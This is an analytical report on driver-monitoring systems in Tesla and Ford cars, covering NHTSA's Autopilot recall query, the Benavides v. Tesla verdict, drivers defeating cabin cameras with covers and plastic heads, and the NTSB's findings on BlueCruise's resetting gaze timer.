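NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the update had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars by January 2026, or 98.8%, up from just under 90% in the first report in May 2024. Recalls that require a visit to a garage rarely come close to this rate. But the rate only counts installations and doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. An owner could have the update without ever turning on the optional mode.

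### The recall query

On the day NHTSA closed EA22-002, it opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to find out whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons: cars had crashed after getting the update, early tests had raised doubts, one part of the remedy was optional, and Tesla had made related changes outside the recall.

By then the agency knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all three kinds of crash identified in the investigation had happened again.

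The count of 20 crashes is hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. It works out to between four and five a month over the four and a half months after the recall. In the last year that the investigation covered in full, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these kinds, or 18 a month. Comparing the two rates is probably unfair, because Tesla sent out the update gradually, so many cars did not have it for part of the later period, and the later count was preliminary. The remedy did not eliminate the problem, but these crashes don't show that it failed to reduce it.

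In a preliminary laboratory test, NHTSA's vehicle research centre compared cars before and after the update, with the cabin camera obscured after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. Any earlier warnings in an updated car therefore seem to depend on the camera. If so, a driver who blocks the camera gets much the same warnings as before the recall, and so may the owner of an older Tesla that never had one. Drivers have since tried several ways of defeating these cameras. The test concerned only when the warnings began, so the suspension rule could still have made a difference to someone who ignored them.

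The optional part of the remedy was meant for drivers who cancel Autopilot's steering without noticing. In cars already on the road, the update left it off by default. Owners had to find it in a menu and could turn it off again, which NHTSA's testers found they could do while driving. The drivers most likely to turn it on are presumably the careful ones who already know about the problem, so making it optional is a poor way to protect those who don't.

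NHTSA also worried that the remedy might not be permanent. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows activation, and the period over which the car samples the driver's behaviour. NHTSA did not say whether this made the check stricter or looser. A company has good reason to adjust a monitor that annoys attentive drivers, but it can reverse a software remedy as easily as it installed it. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had issued two other updates outside the recall, one for crashes on wet roads and one for high-speed crashes in turn lanes.

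NHTSA required Tesla to supply, by 1 July 2024, weekly mileage with and without the update, the number of warnings, every car's strikes and strikeouts, and any estimates of how many crashes each change would prevent. NHTSA could then compare crashes per mile with and without the update and check whether suspended drivers behaved better afterwards.

No closing document has appeared in the more than two and a half years since the query opened, so it seems to still be open in December 2026. NHTSA has meanwhile opened separate investigations of FSD, which the query does not cover. The public evidence on the remedy therefore still dates mostly from spring 2024, before drivers had much time to adapt to it.

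### Who is to blame

Tesla regards the driver as the operator of the car. Its recall report states that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road and intervene when necessary, and that the danger arises when they misuse the system. There are good arguments for this view. The manual clearly states what drivers must do, the car reminds them, and someone who picks up a phone at 60 mph does so by choice. No monitor can force a person to concentrate, and a company held responsible for every lapse might add so many alerts that drivers would switch the system off.

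NHTSA argues that Tesla should have expected drivers to misuse Autopilot. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), its closing summary of the investigation, the agency concludes that the mismatch between weak checks and a capable system created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do. It says this gap led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", and found that foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

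The idea is much older than automated driving. In a 1975 case about wheels that broke on General Motors pickup trucks, the company blamed owners for overloading them. A federal appeals court held that a vehicle can have a defect even when owners' abuse contributes to the failures, as long as the abuse is reasonably foreseeable. By that reasoning, a warning in Autopilot's manual isn't enough if Tesla knows that many drivers will ignore it. Changing the cars is also more practical than trying to change how people drive, because Tesla can update two million cars at once.

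It is less clear how far foreseeability should extend. The use of wheel weights was foreseeable too, at least after NHTSA's 2018 letter about the Autopilot Buddy. Most people would still blame a driver who deliberately disables a safeguard more than one whose attention drifts after an hour on an empty road. NHTSA didn't have to distinguish between the two, because the drivers it investigated had done what the monitor required. The question also applies to AI products, and OpenAI has since raised misuse as a defence in a lawsuit over ChatGPT.

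### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to assign shares of the blame for a crash on the night of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had stopped with her to look at the stars.

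According to Kushner, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on a road it wasn't meant for, that its monitoring did not keep them attentive, and that its marketing led them to trust the car too much. Tesla replied that McGee alone was responsible. He was driving 17 mph over the limit with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla also said that no technology available in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

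Tesla also pointed out that McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months of ownership, one of them on the night of the crash. This record counts against McGee, who can hardly have misunderstood the rules after 23 lockouts, but it also counts against Tesla, because each lockout lasted only until he next put the car in park. Under the rule Tesla introduced with the recall, he would have lost Autopilot for a week after the third or fifth strikeout.

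Tesla had said that it could not produce a full record of what Autopilot detected before the crash, but a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered one from the car's computer. The system had registered the stop sign, the end of the road and the parked vehicle, yet it gave no forward-collision warning. The last alert to the driver came 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. Tesla's Autopilot manager testified that someone at the company had most likely deleted its copy, probably in a large batch of files. Tesla denied intentionally suppressing the data and said that it had been unable to find them. A carmaker's account is hard to check when the company holds most of the evidence about its own monitor, and NHTSA relied on Tesla's narratives for many of the 956 crashes it reviewed.

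On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. This was the first time a jury had held the company liable for a death in a case tied directly to Autopilot. The split is compatible with much of what both sides say about responsibility, since the jury thought the driver was mostly to blame but the car was still defective. It doesn't show how much weight the jury gave the monitoring compared with the marketing or the choice of road.

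The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to USA Today's *Tesla loses bid to overturn $243 million Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla (2026) told investors that it had filed a notice of appeal on 16 March and believed that neither the facts nor the law justified the damages.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla in a brief dated 9 July, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. A limit based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million, but one based on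 the full $129 million would not reduce it. The appeal was still pending that month, and no decision has surfaced since.

Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could hear them. One concerned Genesis Mendoza, who died in February 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 mph, hit a fire truck that was blocking a California highway to protect the scene of an earlier crash. Collisions of this kind had prompted NHTSA's investigation. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The site reported the settlement, whose terms are confidential, on 3 September 2026.

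## Sunglasses, covers and false faces in front of cabin cameras

A steering-wheel weight has no effect on a camera, so a driver who wants to get past one has to hide their eyes or show it something that passes for an attentive face. Drivers have tried sunglasses, covered lenses and plastic heads. How much hiding their eyes helps depends mainly on what the car does when the camera can't see them clearly.

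### From a picture to a warning

Camera monitoring is a chain of estimates that the software repeats many times a second. It finds a face in the image, marks points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, and fits them to a model of a head to work out which way the head points. Then it locates the pupils and estimates how far the eyes have turned within the head. For movement in a single plane, such as up and down, the two angles add:

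gaze angle = head angle + eye angle

A driver whose head faces the road (0°) can still be looking 40° below it, quite possibly at a phone. A monitor that measured only head angle would read 0° and miss the downward gaze.

In the last step, the software times how long the driver looks away from directions it treats as part of driving, such as the road ahead and the mirrors. The car warns the driver if they look away too long. The same images can also show signs of sleepiness. Tesla's drowsiness warning uses eye closure, blink length, yawning and head position, according to Electrek.

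Cabin camera software can classify a driver as "attentive", "inattentive" or "unknown". Covering the lens produces "unknown". With sunglasses, the camera may still be able to measure the driver's head angle but not the eye angle. A false face that works produces a wrong "attentive" result, which is worse than "unknown" because nothing prompts the software to fall back on another check.

### Infrared light and the position of the camera

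An ordinary camera needs light in the cabin, and dark lenses hide the eyes from it much as they do from a person. An infrared camera works at night because its own lamps light the face with near-infrared, which is just outside human vision. Many lenses that look dark to people let near-infrared through, but some block it. In the manual for the 2025 Leaf, Nissan warns that the monitor may fail if the driver wears sunglasses that block a lot of infrared, a mask, a hat or eyeliner, or squints against glare. Most drivers who wear these things aren't trying to cheat the monitor.

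*Tesla's In-Car Cameras Raise Privacy Concerns* (Consumer Reports, 2021) reported that BMW, Ford, GM and Subaru used infrared to track the driver's eyes or head, while Tesla had a video camera above the rear-view mirror.

BMW put its sensor in the instrument cluster. A camera there faces the driver almost head-on and from slightly below, which helps when the driver looks down or wears a brimmed hat. But the steering wheel can block its view, a problem that Nissan's manual also lists. A camera by the mirror is above the driver and to one side. The wheel doesn't block it, and it can capture the driver's hands, lap and shoulders, but a brim hides the eyes more easily and lowered eyelids can look much like closed ones.

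### AAA's road test

AAA tried to trick driver monitors without devices as part of *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), a wider comparison of cameras and steering-wheel sensing. The study covered two cars with infrared cameras, a Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester, and two that monitored only the wheel, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3. Four AAA researchers drove each car at 63 mph on a California toll road, by day and at night, behind a lead car and with a colleague watching the traffic. In the first two conditions, they took their hands off the wheel and either looked down with their head facing forward or turned both head and eyes toward the centre console. After each alert they looked up for about five seconds and then looked away again, until ten minutes had passed.

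The camera-based cars gave an alert after 5 to 8 seconds on average, and the wheel-based cars took about 50 seconds longer. Tesla's alerts came after 37 to 39 seconds every time, while Hyundai's took from under 20 seconds to about two minutes. Darkness made no notable difference to the camera-based cars' alert times. Low sun on the driver's face delayed their alerts modestly, but only when the driver's head faced the road and the software had to rely on the eyes.

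AAA also calculated that the share of time drivers were engaged was about five times as high in the camera-based cars. That figure deserves less weight than the alert times. Testers were instructed to look up for five seconds after every alert, so it is mostly another way of counting alerts, which a real driver might ignore.

In the third condition, the researchers tried to prevent the alerts by moving their eyes, their heads and the wheel. Carey reports in *Face It*, AAA's press release, that they went an average of 5.65 minutes without an alert in the wheel-based cars and 2.25 minutes in the camera-based ones. The cameras still did better, but their advantage was much smaller than with ordinary inattention, when the wheel-based cars had taken roughly nine times as long to respond instead of two and a half times. Deliberate evasion made the time without an alert about six times as long in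 the wheel-based cars and about twenty times as long in the camera-based ones.

The test used only four trained testers and four cars from 2020 and 2021, so it can't show how well cameras work in general. It may also understate how well owners can evade the monitors. In three of the four cars, the testers evaded the monitor for longer at night. AAA attributes this to practice rather than darkness, and an owner has months to practise. But the testers found that the cameras took more effort to evade, so some owners may not bother. Carey adds that neither kind of monitor switched the automation off after repeated warnings.

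BMW told Fortune (2024) that its tests had found no clear advantage in turning on the monitoring camera in a system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. This is hard to reconcile with AAA's results, unless BMW was measuring how drivers behave rather than how soon the car alerts them. AAA measured only the alerts, so BMW could be right about behaviour, but it would need to publish its data to show this.

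### What happens when the lens is covered

Covering the lens helps a driver only if the car is less strict without the camera. If the car won't steer itself while the lens is covered, the driver gains nothing. If it goes back to checking the wheel, the driver gets the slower monitor, and a steering-wheel weight becomes useful again. Computer-security engineers call forcing a system to fall back on a weaker protection a downgrade attack.

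In late 2021, Consumer Reports could block a Tesla's cabin camera without the car warning the driver, slowing down or switching off Autopilot or FSD, according to Insurance Journal. Even uncovered, the camera only adjusted the older check for hands on the wheel. When the driver's eyes left the road, the car shortened the time it allowed with hands off the wheel, according to Tesla North's *Consumer Reports Praises Ford, GM Driver Monitoring Systems, But Not Tesla*. If the driver kept a hand on the wheel, the car gave no warning wherever the driver looked, even at a phone.

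Ford's system, by contrast, would not engage when the camera was blocked. In *Driver Monitoring Systems by Ford and GM Are Only Ones to Earn*, published in January 2022, Consumer Reports gave extra points only to those two companies. Kelly Funkhouser, who had taken part in its empty-seat test of Autopilot, said no car should let a driver turn on the automation if the camera can't see them.

Tesla moved slowly towards this. By June 2022, an update had added a warning for a covered camera, but only when FSD was on. In December 2023, after the recall update, Washington Post columnist Fowler put a sticker over his lens and found that Autosteer still started, though with more reminders to hold the wheel. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Controversy Continues After Software Update* (2023) quotes him asking why Tesla would allow that. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Still Not Safe Enough,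 Consumer Reports Says* reports that when Consumer Reports tested the recall update, Autopilot worked on every type of road with the camera fully covered, and the car gave no warnings to pay attention when the driver rested one hand on the wheel. NHTSA's laboratory test with an obscured camera is consistent with these results.

According to a later release note, Tesla made the cabin camera its main monitor, so drivers who watch the road get far fewer reminders. Notebookcheck reports that the car returns to torque sensing if it has no cabin camera, if visibility in the cabin is too low, or if the driver is wearing sunglasses or a low-brimmed hat.

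Covers and sunglasses call for different responses. Many attentive drivers wear sunglasses, and a car that refused to steer for anyone wearing them would deny the feature to a lot of honest customers. An infrared camera works through many sunglasses, and a strict hands-on rule is a reasonable fallback for the rest. Hardly anyone needs to drive with a covered camera. If the camera is dirty or broken, or the driver dislikes being filmed, the driver can clean it, uncover it or do without the feature. Refusing to engage when the camera is covered would cause few false alarms, and Ford was already doing it in 2022, so Tesla's choice to let its system operate anyway is hard to defend.

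### Plastic heads, prints and screens

A covered lens can alert the car to a problem, but a false face may not. In June 2026, WIRED reported that Chinese shopping sites were selling small plastic heads, some modelled on celebrities, for Tesla owners to put in front of the cabin camera. According to InsideEVs' retelling, one driver used a head for 250 miles of a 400-mile trip and went 30 minutes without an interruption while he ate sunflower seeds with one hand and filmed with the other. Other owners used small screens or lenticular prints, which show a different image as the viewing angle changes. Some of the screens showed blinking eyes, according to Electrek's *Tesla's self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads*.

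In 2021, soon after Tesla began using its cabin camera to check on drivers, Electrek described a video in which a hacker tried to trick the camera with pictures.

The evidence that the heads work comes from drivers' accounts and customer reviews. It shows a real weakness but doesn't include a success rate. The one detailed case is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the driver mentioned only 30 minutes without an alert, while driving 250 miles at 65 mph takes nearly four hours. Fooling the camera for half an hour is still dangerous, because a driver who looks away for a few seconds can miss a stopped car.

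### Drivers asleep on video

NBC News collected 43 videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep or otherwise not supervising, 17 of them posted in 2026. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while FSD is running. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," he said. In the earlier interviews, Tesla users were likewise more willing to drive hands-free with a system they trusted.

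The videos show that some drivers do this, but give almost no indication of how common it is among the roughly 3.2 million Teslas with FSD. Some clips may be staged, and most people who fall asleep at the wheel don't film it. The increase in 2026 could be because more drivers sleep, more cars have FSD, or posting such clips has become fashionable. A video also may not show which system was on. Carscoops, for example, could not tell whether one sleeping driver in a Model X was using FSD or Autopilot.

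A driver who sleeps undetected may not have been trying to evade the monitoring. If sunglasses hide closed eyes from the camera, the system has missed a sleeping driver, even if the driver put them on because of the sun. Some drivers told NBC that they had used sunglasses or blocked the camera to get around the monitoring, but others may have just found that the car let them sleep. Tesla could help settle the question by publishing how many hours its cars spend on FSD while the camera can't see the driver's eyes.

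On 9 September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, about the videos and asked for answers by the end of the month. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, 2026) lists his questions. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the camera with an obstructed lens or a driver in sunglasses or a hat, how many crashes since January 2024 had involved drowsy or inattentive drivers, and what findings would lead the agency to call the monitoring a safety defect. The last question is the most useful, because the agency would find it harder to change a standard it had already stated.

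Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that Tesla, Duffy's department and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* predicted that the congressman's letter would achieve little by the deadline, since letters from Congress rarely move an agency on their own. NHTSA is conducting an engineering analysis of FSD, but it examines whether the system copes with poor visibility on the road, not whether it detects a driver asleep behind sunglasses.

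Detecting sleep is only useful if the car then acts on it, because a driver who has passed out can't respond to a louder chime. According to Axios' *Consumer Reports* (2022), Ford's and GM's systems bring the car to a safe stop if the driver fails to react to several alerts.

### Telling a live face from a false one

A liveness check tests whether a face belongs to a living person who is present. One way is to measure depth, which can reveal a print or a screen because it is flat. A small plastic head has the shape of a face, but a depth sensor can still detect that it is far too small to be real. A single ordinary camera has more trouble judging size, since a small head close to the lens can fill as much of the picture as a real one farther away.

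Infrared also helps, because skin, paper and plastic reflect it differently. Most screens emit very little of it, so a face on a screen may look dark to the camera. Software can also look for movement, such as irregular blinks and the way a head sways as the car turns, though a screen showing blinking eyes would pass a crude version of this test. The software can also check whether the head is joined to a neck and shoulders in the driver's seat, which a camera by the mirror is well placed to see.

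There is little public evidence that production cars use these checks. Electrek urged Tesla to add liveness detection and to compare the face with the position of the body, and the drivers' accounts suggest that any such check in their cars was weak. The other carmakers' infrared cameras provide part of what the checks need, but they don't show that the software looks for false faces. Regulators may know more. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 after eighteen months of work and more than 400 requirements, but Popa reports that its assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so if it tested false faces, outsiders can't learn the result.

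False alarms are one reason for carmakers to hesitate. Suppose a share c of drives involve a false face, the check catches a share h of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of real faces. The share of flags that are correct is then

ch / (ch + f(1 − c))

Nobody knows what share of drives involve a false face, but suppose it is one in 1,000. If a check caught 95% of false faces and wrongly flagged 1% of real ones, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, about 90% would be. Until a check is that good, the car should respond to a flag with something mild, such as asking for a hand on the wheel, and keep suspensions for repeated flags.

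### The pressure for fewer reminders

Carmakers hear mostly from people who want less monitoring, because drivers complain about the warnings they get and not about those the system failed to give. On New Year's Eve 2022, a Twitter user suggested letting drivers with more than 10,000 miles on the FSD test version turn off the steering reminder. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and said an update was coming in January. The Intercept (2023) reported that NHTSA was looking into the exchange. Mileage is a poor reason to relax the check, because drivers tend to trust the system more as they drive more miles with it.

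Tesla made similar promises in August 2025, saying that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and, two days later, that there would be fewer "nags". Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, cited both statements in a list of questions to the company. She asked whether Tesla still held that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times, and how that fit with a new feature that suggested FSD to drivers the car judged drowsy.

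A system can give fewer reminders without monitoring drivers less closely. About half of the Autopilot warnings in the IIHS study went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, and a good camera could avoid most of those warnings while still catching everyone who needed one. But a promise to reduce the need for attention implies that the car needs less supervision, and a better camera doesn't change how much supervision the car needs.

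The drowsiness feature is harder to defend. Under a 2025 software update, a Tesla that detected a sleepy driver could display "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Krishnamoorthi argued that suggesting FSD to a drowsy driver is different from suggesting it to an alert driver who has drifted out of lane. Charlie Klauer, a researcher at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, warned that taking tasks away from tired people could backfire, according to Futurism. A drowsy person may be safer with the car steering for the few miles to the next exit, but partial automation depends on supervision, and the car has just detected that this driver may not be able to provide it. A message telling the driver to stop and rest would avoid the problem.

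According to Electrek (2026), Tesla also tightened its camera monitoring throughout 2026 and was moving towards using the camera to verify the driver's identity before FSD engages.

### Privacy in the cabin

Some drivers object to the camera itself. In 2021, Tesla let owners choose whether to share the cabin camera's crash clips with the company. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, told Consumer Reports that insurers, police and others might obtain any footage a car records. Funkhouser worried that Tesla would use the video to prove that a driver had been distracted rather than to prevent the distraction.

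Those fears became easier to understand in 2023, when nine former Tesla employees told Reuters that some staff had privately shared sensitive images from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022 (Fortune, 2023). Fortune's examples are of garages and a naked man approaching a vehicle, so they don't show that anyone shared footage of drivers. But an owner who reads about them has a fair reason to distrust a camera pointed at the driver's seat.

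Driver monitoring doesn't require the car to send or even keep any video, because the software can analyze each image and discard it. BMW, Ford, GM and Subaru all told Consumer Reports in 2021 that their systems recorded nothing, though this is the companies' own account. Discarding the images addresses most of the privacy objection, but it leaves investigators with little evidence of what the driver was doing before a crash, or of how often drivers put false faces in front of the lens. Recording only the monitor's results, such as how long the eyes were out of view, would preserve much of that evidence without storing images of the driver.

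Identity checks are harder to reconcile with privacy, since the car needs a stored record of a face to compare with the driver's. The Chinese version of *Cabin Camera*, a page in Tesla's Model 3 manual, says that images never leave the vehicle and that the camera does no facial recognition or identity verification. If Tesla brings identity checks to China, it will have to withdraw the statement about recognition and verification, but it could still keep images in the vehicle by storing the face data there. An identity check also wouldn't replace a liveness check, because a driver could pass it at the start of a trip and then put a plastic head in front of the lens.

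## Ford BlueCruise: satisfying the monitor without watching the road

In two fatal Ford crashes in early 2024, the driver monitor classified both drivers as attentive in the last seconds before they hit stopped vehicles. The infrared camera had a clear view of each driver, and investigators reported no defeat device, such as a plastic head or a lens cover, in either car.

### The five-second timer

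BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, has a hands-free mode that works only on highways Ford has approved. Drivers may let go of the wheel in this mode, so a camera pointed at the driver is the only check left. Its software sorts the driver's gaze into zones, such as the windscreen, the centre screen and the footwells, and counts only looking at the windscreen as watching the road.

A driver who looks away from the road for five seconds straight gets a first alert, normally a message and a chime. If the driver ignores it, the car makes the sound continuous, adds an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. But the NTSB found that the five-second timer reset whenever the camera registered a look at the windscreen, even one lasting a fifth of a second.

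### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Mustang Mach-E east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, in hands-free mode. He was travelling at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit, and following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in the middle lane. Investigators could not determine why it had stopped, though its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

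The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda in time to change lanes. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died.

The monitor alerted the Ford driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. It also recorded where he looked in the final five seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Driver's gaze | Length of look |
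|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

He looked at the screen for four of the five seconds. No single look came near the five-second limit, and each glance up restarted the timer, so he got no alert in that time. The monitor rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence.

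Drivers can easily miss a hazard in glances that short. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, and people given a brief look at each scene missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Few drivers expect a stopped car on a nearly empty highway at night. In a simulator study the board also cites, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and did not crash.

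### Resetting the timer or adding up the glances

A monitor can instead add up the time a driver spends looking away. In a made-up example, a driver looks at a screen for 4 seconds, glances at the road for half a second, and repeats this for the whole trip. A monitor with a five-second timer that resets at every glance would never warn this driver. A monitor that warns when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in the last 30 would, and Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, also uses that limit.

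| Time into the trip | What the driver has just done | Resetting timer | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | Looked at the screen | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 4.5 s | Glanced at the road | 0 s | 4.0 s |
| 8.5 s | Looked at the screen | 4.0 s | 8.0 s |
| 9.0 s | Glanced at the road | 0 s | 8.0 s |
| 11.0 s | Looked at the screen | 2.0 s | 10.0 s: warning |

The first monitor never warns this driver, who spends 89% of the trip looking at the screen, while the second warns after 11 seconds. A driver can learn the second rule too, but can't avoid a warning while looking away for more than a third of the time.

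A cumulative timer produces more false alarms. A driver in heavy traffic may well spend a third of the time looking at mirrors and instruments, and a monitor that counts only the windscreen as the road would record all of that as time spent looking away. A cumulative timer therefore needs a broader definition of watching the road than Ford's.

It is uncertain whether a running total would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The NTSB says that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That slightly overstates it, because the look that set off the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before the impact. Even so, the known looks come to at least 10 seconds in any 30-second window from the second alert onwards, so a running total would have reached its limit by the time of that alert, which he received anyway. It would then have kept warning him until the impact,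 whereas Ford's monitor stopped once he looked up. However, under Euro NCAP's version, a two-second look at the road clears the total, and the records don't show whether he took one.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E hands-free at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them and lost control. The Ford hit the Elantra without braking, and both people who had stopped died.

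The monitor had alerted the woman once, 26 seconds before the impact. For the last five seconds, it recorded her as looking at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a picture the camera saved from two seconds before the impact shows her sitting upright with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object that looks like a phone.

Phone records show no call or text at that moment, and neither the police nor the NTSB could examine the phone itself, so nobody knows what was on the screen. The NTSB still thinks she was probably using it.

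Many other things went wrong in this crash. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and she had also used cannabis at some point. At 71 mph, the road's curve and crest meant she could see the Elantra for at most five seconds, and the swerving car may have blocked her view for part of that time. At the speed limit, she would have had nearly eight seconds. A monitor that detected the phone could have warned her earlier in the drive, but she would still have been drunk and driving 27 mph over the limit.

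### The stand-in driver

In November 2024, investigators used a similar Mach-E, parked at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, to test whether the monitor could have recorded a look at a phone as a look at the road. They matched a stand-in driver's posture to the saved picture and connected a live display of the zone the software assigned to his gaze. He looked in turn at marks on the windscreen, marks just below it, and a phone held in his line of sight to the road.

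When the driver looked at the phone, the software recorded him as looking through the windscreen, whether he held it upright or sideways. It was otherwise accurate. It recorded his glances at the marks below the windscreen as off the road, though in one case its output flickered between two zones while he leaned to see past the phone.

The test used one car and one driver, a man three inches taller than the woman he stood in for. It is still enough to establish the flaw, because the flaw follows from geometry. The camera estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, and a phone held at arm's length can be in exactly the same direction as a truck 300 feet away. The camera also couldn't see the phone, because it points at the driver's face from the steering column. The test can't show how often drivers hold a phone in that position.

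In principle, the system could estimate how far away a driver is looking from how much their eyes turn inward, since eyes turn inward to focus on something close. If the pupils are 2.5 inches apart and a phone is 20 inches away, each eye turns in by about 3.6°. But Ford's gaze tracking can be off by as much as 4.1°, so this signal would be hard to rely on. Detecting the phone itself is probably easier, for instance with a second camera that can see the driver's hands.

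### Recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB concluded that Ford's resetting timer "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction" and that the second flaw would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without an alert. It asked Ford to make the monitors in its new cars warn about short glances that add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at objects in front of it, and time alerts to minimize the time drivers spend looking away from the road. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation.

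The board also wants Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to restrict how far above the speed limit drivers can set the cruise control that reads speed limits. Drivers can now set it up to 20 mph over. Both changes would help a driver whose inattention the monitor has missed.

It gave Ford some credit for checking drivers' gaze, which is an improvement on relying on wheel torque alone, and for restricting the hands-free mode to approved highways, a safeguard it had been asking other carmakers to adopt since 2017.

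Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would take the recommendations under "serious consideration", according to the CNN report carried by KTVZ. The monitor did work as Ford built it to, but the board objects to the rule Ford chose for it. Ford also pointed out that one of the two Mach-E drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to Shepardson. That is a good reason not to blame the Philadelphia crash mainly on the monitor, but it doesn't apply to the San Antonio crash, where police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated.

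Ford said drivers can't use BlueCruise above 80 mph, according to ArcaMax. In the 2022 cars, that limit applied only to the hands-free mode, and the hands-on mode worked up to 113 mph. The NTSB can only recommend changes. NHTSA, which can enforce them, still had its own investigation of the crashes open when ArcaMax reported Ford's reply.

Ford was also slow to learn that its monitor had missed distracted drivers. It found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The board therefore wants cars with partial automation to report serious crashes to their makers automatically and to record the alerts they gave. Without these reports and records, a carmaker can't count how often its monitor classifies a distracted driver as attentive.

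### How drivers learn the rules

The IIHS study followed 14 people new to Autopilot for a month. As they got used to the car, they set off more first reminders and fewer escalated ones. This is better evidence that drivers learn how a monitor works than the two crashes, which can't show whether those drivers had learned how theirs worked.

Mueller and colleagues also found that drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. Many of the early reminders were therefore false alarms under the hands-on rule, while most of the later ones were correct. In both weeks, drivers whose hands were off took about 2.8 seconds to put one back, but in the fourth week they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

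Tesla displayed its reminders about the steering wheel on the centre screen, so a driver who was watching the road with relaxed hands had to look away to read them. While a first reminder was showing, the share of time that drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, and it recovered afterwards.

Harsher measures seem to have worked better. Strikeouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. But most came from a single driver, and three of the four drivers who had a strikeout tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes. The study's main limitation is that it analysed only the ten seconds before and after each alert, so it shows that drivers became less attentive in those moments, but not whether they did over the whole trip.

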